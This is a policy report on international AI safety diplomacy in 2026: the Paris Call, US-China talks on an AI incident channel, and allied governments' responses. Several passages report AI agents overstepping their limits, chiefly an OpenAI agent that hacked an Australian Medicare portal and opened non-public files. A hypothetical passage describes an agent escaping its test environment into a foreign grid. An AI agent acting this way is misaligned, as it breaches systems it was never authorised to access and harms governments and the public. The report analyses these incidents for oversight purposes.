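Those two companies went further on 9 November, when they signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by Emmanuel Macron, the French president. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including Microsoft and Mistral, signed it. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

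The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Call for Control, the Security Council briefing and a meeting on AI at the G7 summit in Évian among the earlier efforts that helped prepare for it. The G7 is a group of seven large Western-aligned economies that includes the United States. Its leaders had talked with the heads of AI companies at Évian on 17 June. Of the seven, only France and Canada signed in November. Informal talks within the G7 had kept the United States involved, but they had not produced a safety text that all seven would sign in Paris.

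ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes what the signatories promised. They will

- build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and to loss of control;
- publish evaluation results that are not sensitive in a standard format, in one public repository;
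- strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

The developers also agreed to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to have ways of shutting the models down. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm.

Much of the Call restates in more detail what governments had hoped for at Bletchley. The French presidency presented it as the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to an international response, though its text cites the Frontier Safety Commitments that developers made in Seoul in 2024. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. A developer could sign it, publish its own assessment of a dangerous model, and still release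 the model.

The common framework is to build on the Network's work. The United States belongs to the Network, so American officials could help carry out a declaration that their government did not sign.

The signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to interpret because the White House reportedly made a request to both companies in September. In November both publicly promised to support independent evaluation, and Bessent took part in the meeting. Either Washington did not mind, or the companies judged that promising to cooperate was much less likely to cause trouble than handing over a model. Both explanations suggest that the promise carried little risk for them.

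### A Russian draft with Western opponents

Later in November a UN committee approved an AI resolution drafted by Russia and co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, and the full Assembly was due to take up the text in December. The resolution opposes a monopoly on AI by a few countries and companies, supports wider access for developing countries, and excludes military uses, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). Sputnik belongs to the Russian state, and both outlets rely on a Russian diplomat for the claim that Western countries used "pretexts" to delay important decisions.

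The United States very probably voted against the November resolution, and if it did, dozens of countries voted with it, compared with one in February. Both votes concerned the UN's role in AI, and the French declaration of February 2025 had also warned against concentration in the AI market. Many governments seem to have cared a good deal about who wrote the resolution and whether it would commit them to sharing technology. Counting the February and November votes together would give a confusing picture of American isolation.

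### How much a name is worth

Signing a non-binding text is easy for a government, and Biden's signature at Bletchley did not oblige Trump to do anything. Refusing can be harder because it draws attention, so observers can usually learn more from a refusal than from a signature.

But governments also abstain or refuse to sign for tactical reasons. Ukraine abstained in the vote on the scientific panel because one of the 40 experts, Andrei Neznamov, was Russian, not because of AI governance. France did not sign the Call for Control but hosted a rather similar declaration within two months.

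The breadth of a text also affects how many countries sign it. The 2025 Paris declaration, on openness and sustainability, had 61 signatories. The September Call for Control, on testing and oversight, had 20, and the more detailed Paris Call of November 2026 had 6. A general text is easier to accept, and Macron's November meeting was small, so these totals do not mean that support for cooperation fell by nine-tenths. ABC Color names eight visiting governments besides the American one. Of those eight and France, the host, six signed, while Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone did not. Five of the six had also signed the Call for Control, so France was the only new signatory. Both calls remain open, and the totals may grow.

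Governments back the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, by name. The 2025 edition had 33 backers by one count, and the 2026 edition had 29 by another. The two counts come from different sources, which may not have treated bodies such as the EU in the same way, so the difference does not establish that four governments left. Finding out whether the United States withdrew its support requires checking the named backers, not the totals.

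Signatures can be a misleading guide to how closely a country follows the United States on AI, and Britain is the best example. Like the United States, it stayed out of the Paris declaration, the Call for Control and the Paris Call. But it did not join the United States in voting against the scientific panel, and its foreign secretary asked the Security Council for global standards at the same meeting where Kratsios warned against global governance.

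### Did Washington weaken the texts?

The summits were moving away from safety before Trump could have had much influence on them. The host governments called the first the AI Safety Summit, the Paris summit the AI Action Summit and the Indian summit the AI Impact Summit. Trump had been in office for 22 days when the Paris declaration came out, and British officials said they had worked on it with France "throughout the process", which suggests that most of the drafting was done before he took office. Its themes of sustainability and market concentration were also unlikely to have come from him. France and India, which organised the Paris summit together, had their own reasons to emphasise AI's opportunities over its dangers. France, for example, has an important AI developer, Mistral. The drafters may have softened some passages in the hope of an American signature, but the United States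 did not sign.

The texts of late 2026 also count against the theory that the United States weakened the wording. American opposition to global governance was loud and frequent by then, but the Call for Control and the Paris Call are more specific about severe risks and remedies than anything governments had signed in 2025. The obvious reason is that AI agents had broken into real systems that summer, and the Call for Control mentions such intrusions. Alarm spread among other governments while the United States kept its distance. At the General Assembly, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

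A more plausible version of the theory is that the 2026 texts may have been strong because the United States did not sign them, and that a text needing its signature would have been weaker. The UN resolution of August 2025 fits this version, since every country let it pass and it created two bodies without powers. But the United States was not the only government that wanted the bodies to be weak. Iraq, speaking for the same group of developing countries that Uruguay later represented, stressed national sovereignty during the debate, and the group said it had already shown "considerable flexibility".

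American policy had a clearer effect on who took part than on the content of the texts. Most of the leading developers are in the United States, so its absence limits what the other signatories can do. The European Commission, which backed the Call for Control, already enforces an AI law on companies that do business in the EU. Most of the other signatories have little power over American developers, so the mandatory tests they asked for depend on those developers' willingness to cooperate or on a law that Congress has not passed.

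## What the United States and China have agreed on AI risk

After January 2025 the United States stayed out of most multilateral texts on AI risk, but in September 2026 it agreed with China to hold talks on AI risk and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The agreement suggests that pursuing AI dominance does not simply end cooperation, even with China, the main rival in Trump's case for dominance.

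### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their governments' first official talks on AI. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, must make the decision to use nuclear weapons (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Neither president gave up anything he was known to want, but the agreement specifies a decision and who must make it, which makes it more precise than anything the two governments have published together on AI since.

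### The September agreement

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. The summits produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, along with tariff cuts and a longer trade truce, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The United States proposed an AI incident alert system shortly before the Washington summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and left chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). CCTV News reported that Bessent and Vice-Premier He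 Lifeng led the meeting.

The officials responsible for AI incidents also bargain over tariffs and farm exports. This gives the AI talks powerful sponsors but also exposes them to trade disputes. Disagreements over food standards and a tax had stalled Britain's Tech Prosperity Deal with the United States, and the American trade truce with China runs only until 10 January 2027.

The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

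| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | The countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

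The passages are so alike that negotiators must have settled the wording together. The one open disagreement is over what to call the technology. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", but the Chinese passage uses "AI" throughout.

The shared gaps matter much more than the differences. Stan notes that the White House did not say what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what notice the governments would have to give each other. Haste may be one reason. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been very short and that the two countries would discuss specifics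 in November.

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. That reluctance seems at odds with having just made a safety agreement.

### What Bessent wanted from the talks

Bessent gave a fuller account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and discuss how to keep human judgement in command. They would also have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He warned that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide" and made no commitment to slow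 AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)).

The exchange on testing is the surprising item, because China took no part in the 2023 Bletchley session on testing and does not belong to the Network. If American and Chinese testers do compare practices, the Trump administration will have gone further with Beijing on testing than the Biden administration did.

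Bessent offered to discuss testing methods with China only weeks after the White House had reportedly tried to keep British testers away from new American models. The two policies are compatible because Britain wanted access to the models themselves, and a government can easily explain how it tests a model without giving anyone else access to it.

### What Shenzhen settled

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Xi urged Trump to cooperate on preventing AI's security risks and making sure the technology "remains under human control", in the words of the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's official summary of the meeting also recorded a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as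 China’s best option to contain chip row*. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, whose account closely follows the Chinese one, reports that Trump himself asked for wider cooperation on AI. The White House had not yet released its own summary when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

The incident channel was still unfinished. The Straits Times reported that the governments had agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, and that its scope and operation remained unclear. That is weaker than September's agreement to "establish" a channel, though the newspaper may have phrased the same commitment more cautiously.

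Trump was more favorable toward safeguards than he had been in September. He said he and Xi both thought safeguards would be positive, "at least on a minimal basis", but when a reporter asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). After the trip he spoke of "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). He presumably meant rules agreed between the two countries, since he had rejected "globalist" regulation at APEC.

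On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would extend the 2024 promise from nuclear weapons to conventional warfare. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, and Centrum.cz notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but not limits on military systems.

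Even in Bessent's version, nobody has explained how much human involvement is enough. It could mean that a commander approves a whole operation and lets software choose the targets, or that a commander has to confirm every strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

The chip dispute continued regardless. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. China left chips out of its official summary of the meeting.

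United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both governments had confirmed a second round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. Neither seems to have published a result by early December, so it is hard to tell what happened. The newspaper also reported that the deadline agreed in September was the fourth quarter, not November, so a meeting in December might still meet it.

Relations had cooled a little by then. On 30 November American agencies warned companies about the risks of doing business in China, and Beijing accused the agencies of "smearing" the country (WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*). Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

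### How an incident channel would have to work

Suppose an AI agent being tested by an American company escapes its test environment and enters the control network of a Chinese electricity company, where engineers find an unknown program issuing commands. This is plausible, since OpenAI's agents had already broken into an Australian government portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other in such a case that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

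The governments first need to agree that this is an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment manager quoted in the same article, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The American proposal covered incidents that threaten national security. Under that definition, officials in Washington might wait to send a warning until they knew how much damage the agent could do to the grid. If the definition were instead "an agent has left its test environment and reached a foreign network", they could send a warning within minutes, but they would also send many about agents that did nothing harmful. The top item on Yuyuan Tantian's proposed agenda is a shared scale of risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control.

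The two governments also need to agree on which country is responsible for an incident. In the electricity case, the answer is easy because the company runs its own model. But many Chinese models are free to download, and a criminal in a third country could use one to attack an American hospital. Bessent told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. OpenAI's agents are a plain counterexample, but his remark suggests how quickly the two governments could disagree about responsibility.

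Public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent and He can lead a dialogue, but other people would have to be on duty to monitor for alerts. The countries' armed forces are further along. They have a working group on crisis communications, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on unsafe encounters at sea, which met in Shanghai later that month (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)). Either side can still refuse to talk, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when he declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

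A duty to notify is harder to arrange than a telephone line, because the American government may not know that anything has happened. The company has to notice that its agent is missing, work out where it went, and tell Washington, which then has to tell Beijing. Neither Trump's June order nor the September Accord legally required developers to report such an event. A company might also hesitate to report it, since the June order made prosecuting AI-assisted break-ins a priority. Yuyuan Tantian wants the governments to agree on which events they must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if they don't. The last item is the weakest, because no court could punish a government that failed to report, and the other government could only stop sending its own warnings.

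Finally, the Chinese side has to believe the message. If its officials think an accident and an attack are equally likely, and Washington tells them it was an accident, the message alone should leave their estimate of an attack at 50%, because an attacker would tell them the same thing.

Suppose the Americans also send the agent's network addresses, the passwords it has stolen and a log of its commands, so that the Chinese engineers can lock it out. A government with a runaway agent might do this in 80% of cases, and a government mounting an attack in only 10%, because doing so would ruin the attack. The probability of an accident rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. These numbers are made up, but the probability rises whenever an honest sender is more likely than an attacker to hand over the material.

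The exchange on testing could help the channel, because Chinese engineers who already knew how American developers contain their agents, and what the logs normally look like, could check such a message much faster. The channel is difficult to build because the most convincing evidence reveals how the agent got in, and therefore something about what the model can do.

### An opening, a gesture or a gift to China

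LaRoche called a hotline potentially "a step in the right direction", and there is a decent case for that view. Both governments made their commitments in matching words, and Bessent repeated the aims in detail seven weeks later. Yuyuan Tantian reported that people involved were more optimistic than a few months before, though a Chinese state-media account has an incentive to report that. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business publication Caixin, was already arguing that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system.

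Others expected little. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the test was whether the leaders' agreements turned into working arrangements. By early December the channel had no public definition of an incident and no named office, so it was fair to call it symbolic at that point, but ten weeks was too short a time to conclude that it would remain so. The two militaries were still working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, a far more familiar problem, and differing views within the American administration had slowed that work.

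An American hawk would worry instead that the talks could give away part of the lead that the doctrine exists to protect. Detailed incident reports could teach Chinese engineers how American agents work, and tests for biological weapons contain knowledge that nobody should share. But much of the rest is already public, including the Network's guidance on testing and the software that UK AISI uses. The United States would lose its lead by conceding advanced chips or promising to slow down, and the agreement included neither. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thought that Washington wanted to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, and Trump's own summary was "Whoever wins SI wins".

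Chan suggested that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve the talks. If Chan is right, dominance made this cooperation easier, and the cooperation might end if China produces a strong model. The agreement also imposes no requirements on American companies and creates no international body. Michael Kratsios could therefore support "diplomacy and dialogue" with China while still opposing global governance (Stan).

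The agreement is good evidence that a policy of dominance does not necessarily end cooperation, but it does little to show that the policy leaves cooperation unharmed. The United States promised China warnings and a discussion of methods, but not the joint tests and early access to models that Britain stood to lose. The new behaviour of AI agents may also explain the agreement's timing better than any doctrine.

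### What a readout can prove

A readout is one government's account of a conversation, written with its own public in mind. When rivals publish the same commitment in nearly the same words, as the United States and China did in September, they almost certainly agreed to it. Outsiders can't safely conclude the same about a commitment that only one government reports, such as Bessent's rule on military AI, but only that this government wanted credit for it.

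Omissions are harder to interpret. Beijing may have left chips out of its Shenzhen readout because the presidents didn't discuss them, or because they did and made no progress. A readout also can't prove that an incident channel works. Two named offices and a successful test message would be much better evidence. A real warning sent through the channel would be better still, but both governments might keep it secret, particularly if it had stopped them from mistaking an accident for an attack.

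## How allied governments have adjusted

Allied governments' spending, laws and agreements with one another are better evidence of how they have adjusted than their ministers' statements, because no ally gains much by announcing that it has stopped relying on the United States. Since January 2025, some have moved towards the American position on regulation. Others have kept their technical ties and avoided public arguments, and a few have started building arrangements that don't need American consent. Most have done more than one of these at once.

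### Britain's missing AI bill

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, people expected a draft bill by the end of 2024 and a consultation in late 2025, but neither had appeared by March 2026. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 without reviving the bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced his own bill to ban superintelligent AI, but it had no government backing, and such bills rarely become law.

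Explanations differ for why the British government never introduced its AI bill. A Labour supporter of the bill blamed "competing priorities" in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Davé (2026), in *AI Report Card Update!*, suspected a "Washington effect", in which American hostility to regulation made other governments more cautious about regulating. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that voluntary agreements had made Britain the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, and that he would consider legislation if the agreements stopped protecting the public (IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*).

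American attitudes probably prolonged the delay to Britain's AI bill rather than starting it. The draft was already late when Trump took office, though he had won the election in November 2024 and ministers may have been waiting to see what he would do. Britain also kept its digital services tax throughout 2025 under much more explicit American pressure, so it was not giving way on everything. But the bill is easier to give up because, unlike the tax, it would not raise money.

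Within weeks of the interview, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, which tested Narayan's condition for legislating. On 12 October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He announced amendments to an existing cybersecurity bill to cover loss of control and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, saw "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She told ITPro, for *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that the reporting duty might apply only to the operators of essential services that an agent attacks, not to the company whose agent it was.

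Even a stricter British law could not have guaranteed access to American models before release. Parliament can forbid a company to sell an untested model in Britain, but it can't make an American company hand over a model that the US Commerce Department has put under an export licence, as the department did in June 2026. Ministers who wanted to see models before release therefore had a practical reason to keep negotiating, whatever they thought of regulation.

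### What Brussels delayed and what it kept

The European Union postponed part of its AI Act of 2024. The Act puts duties on "high-risk" uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and education, and most of these duties were to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the deadline, and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

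The United States put pressure on Europe over its digital rules through Vance's speech in Paris, CAISI's instructions to resist foreign rules, and Lutnick's visit to Brussels, where he linked relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in digital rules. Lutnick's visit cannot explain the proposal, which the Commission had published five days earlier, but the earlier complaints might have contributed to it.

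Europeans were worried about growth before Trump's second term. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a September 2024 report for the Commission, that regulation was holding back European technology companies. The technical standards companies needed in order to comply also weren't ready. These two reasons are enough to explain a delay, and American pressure probably made it easier for European governments to accept one.

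The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* gives two nearly opposite interpretations of the Omnibus. It first presents the delay as a sign of "growing alignment" with the American approach, since Europeans had also come to see AI as a cure for slow economies. Later, it lists the Omnibus among the results of European fear that Washington could use a "kill switch" on American systems to force a diplomatic agreement. Both may be true, since the legal text will look the same whether a government loosens its rules because it agrees with the Americans or because it wants its own companies to replace American ones.

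The delay does not cover the AI Act's separate rules for frontier models. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, to test them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with powers that neither UK AISI nor CAISI has. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

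The EU's rules are strongest against a company that sells a model in Europe. The EU's cybersecurity agency still needed months of talks before it could test Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplied only to chosen users. South Korea also went ahead with a binding law, the AI Basic Act, which passed in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026. So an ally could keep regulating after the American reversal, at least if it had passed its law beforehand.

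### Warnings that Americans still sign

Some cooperation continued with full US participation. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. On 22 June 2026 the heads of its cybersecurity agencies issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They urged leaders of organisations to act, for example by limiting unnecessary access to their systems. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the statement as a rare call to action. SecurityBrief UK lists senior officials of the American NSA and CISA among the signatories.

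The statement appeared ten days after Lutnick's letter on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, while the controls were still in force. American officials were warning about frontier models together with four allies whose citizens Anthropic could not serve without a licence. The two policies came from different agencies, and a warning is much easier to share than a model because it reveals little about how an attack would work. The statement is good evidence that the cyber agencies still talk to one another, but poor evidence about whether they exchange test results.

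Britain has tried hardest to keep its disagreements with Washington out of sight. In his first speech to the UN General Assembly, on 22 September, Burnham announced that Britain was building an AI defence partnership with the United States (Stan, *'Rise to this moment'*, 2026). It is meant to protect critical infrastructure, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). When the White House's request to hold models back from British testers became public two days later, officials in London played down the effect, Business Standard noted. British testers regained access within weeks. Quiet diplomacy may have worked, but nobody can tell whether a public complaint would have worked faster or made things worse.

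Japan has been quieter still. The Atlantic Council notes that it has a framework agreement with the United States that partly covers critical materials for AI. Japan also still takes part in the Network's technical work, but it signed neither of the autumn's international calls for stronger safeguards. From outside, this could reflect confidence in Washington or a decision not to provoke it.

### Canada looks for partners

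Canada has had more reason than most allies to seek partners other than the United States. It pulled out of trade talks with the United States in August 2026, and Trump then tried to rename Lake Ontario "Lake America", according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. In September Prime Minister Mark Carney proposed a "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the new body would evaluate models before release. Solomon had discussed it with counterparts in the G7, which includes the United States, so even this proposal was not clearly a plan to bypass the United States. The body had not yet launched when he spoke.

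Solomon also convened a meeting of ministers on 18 September. The British government calls them "like-minded ministers", while Solomon called them G20 ministers. He probably met only some of the G20 ministers, because the full group includes the United States, China and Russia, whose governments disagree about AI. Neither account lists the participants or reports any decision.

A more definite result came on 13 October, when Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their testing institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work:

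- standards for AI security that are compatible enough for each country to recognise the other's, and priorities for common international standards;
- sharing information, with "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", and lessons on making society more resilient;
- technical cooperation, including regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them.

Britain and Canada will only "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, the same verb that Britain and the United States used about staff in 2024. The partnership builds on one that Britain and Canada announced in May 2024, under Biden, so it is not simply a reaction to Trump. It uses the channels of an alliance that includes the United States for its most sensitive material. However, the two governments renewed the partnership two days after the press reported that Washington had relented over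 British access, which suggests that they still wanted other partners after Britain regained access.

CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that Canada and Germany are together investing up to C$300 million in LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to design a safer kind of AI, and that Canada's own testing institute received C$50 million in the national AI strategy. But Canada, too, had turned towards the economic benefits of AI after Trump took office. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that when reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was leading the international effort, he pointed to domestic legislation and the money for Bengio.

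### Ninety-two days in Australia

Australia learned in September that an AI agent from the American company OpenAI had broken into a government website in June. OpenAI had told the agent, which ran without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, calling the impact "relatively minor".

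The government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and messages in November. Readers can use the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* to work out how the time was spent.

| Interval in 2026, Australian time | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach (19 June) to OpenAI's internal record of it (by 12 August) | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency that runs the portal (10 September) | At least 29 days |
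| From the email to the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 9 days |

OpenAI notified the Australian government of the breach by email at 2.42 am, using an address that takes security tips from the public, and staff found the message about a day and a half later. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay in those words and called the way the company notified the government unacceptable. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October and said the company had wanted more facts first. He agreed when asked whether Australia "might not have discovered" the breach if OpenAI had not reported it, as Information Age paraphrases the question in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

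An alert agreement between Canberra and Washington would not have helped in the first interval, because OpenAI had not yet noticed what its agent had done. Australia's cybersecurity chief signed the Five Eyes statement three days after the breach, with no way of knowing about it. In the second interval, OpenAI knew about the breach but the Australian government did not. The timeline doesn't show whether American officials knew, but it was OpenAI that notified Australia. A legal duty on developers to report quickly would have helped most in this interval. The last nine days of delay were Australia's fault, or at least resulted from having no agreed contact for such a message.

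In response to the breach, Australia's government is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and wants a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. It is still keen for American AI companies to invest in the country, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

### The honest broker and the G20

Burnham told the UN in September that Britain could act as an "honest broker" on frontier AI because it is "America's closest ally" and has deep ties with the EU. According to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026), he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" and would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue it. The standards would cover transparency and access to models. AP's *British PM says warnings about AI must be heeded* says technology companies would be harder to persuade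 to sign up than governments.

According to ABC Color, Burnham's model was the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups agreed on principles for each country to implement itself. This is a sensible approach to Trump because no international body would regulate anything. But Trump had again rejected global control a few hours before Burnham spoke.

On 30 November Burnham named the planned agreement the Manchester Compact, and 10 Downing Street listed four "guardrails" for it: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. UK AISI was to publish proposed standards before the G20 met in Miami in December, and Burnham offered the institute's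 expertise to other countries. Leaders would sign the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The Straits Times reported that Burnham admitted the world could not wait that long to act.

AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's warning with Trump's priority of beating China. The proposed G20 compact is still an attempt to bring in the United States, which is a member and whose diplomats can weaken or block it. The other leaders could go ahead alone, as they did in Johannesburg in November 2025, when they adopted a declaration at a summit the United States boycotted. A compact without the United States would have the support of many governments, but not the one with authority over most AI companies.

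Britain is also in an awkward position as a broker, because UK AISI's early access depends on American goodwill. Other governments may reasonably wonder how hard Britain would press Washington on their behalf.

### Building without the developers' government

Most allies have combined several responses. The governments do not describe their measures in the terms used below, so the columns are a judgement about what each measure does.

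| Government | Closer to Washington's position | Technical ties, little public argument | Can proceed without Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | No law on frontier developers | Five Eyes; AI defence partnership; talks over model access | Partnership with Canada |
| Canada | Greater stress on economic benefits | Five Eyes | Partnership with Britain; LawZero; Call for Control |
| EU | Delay of high-risk duties | The Network | Binding rules for frontier models; Call for Control |
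| Australia | Courting American AI investment | Five Eyes; the Network | Planned safety law; Call for Control |
| Japan | Framework agreement with the US | The Network | No clear example |
| Singapore | Growth-focused national strategy | The Network | Call for Control |
| South Korea | No clear example | The Network | AI Basic Act |

Through the measures in the last column, allies can agree standards, warn one another, fund research and test any model that is free to download. They cannot look inside a model that an American company hasn't released, or search the company's records for agents that have escaped. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review its own data for such incidents. That is about $180 million a year, twice UK AISI's budget. Even an institute with that much money would need the company's permission to see the data.

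Before Burnham took office, his advisers reportedly wanted to move Britain away from a "US-centric" AI strategy. UnHerd (2026) asked whom they proposed to turn to instead, since the United States and China dominate the field. Both the question and the alarm behind the plan were fair. According to Manthorpe in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, the June cut-off had caused "a major panic" among people who think about AI outside the United States.

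Burnham's autumn budget includes £140 million for "sovereign AI", meant to build up British capabilities, and more than £415 million for AI security, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The security money includes £120 million for UK AISI and £165 million for a biosecurity initiative. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give that initiative up to £200 million in model credits and access, so the American companies could contribute more to it than the British government.

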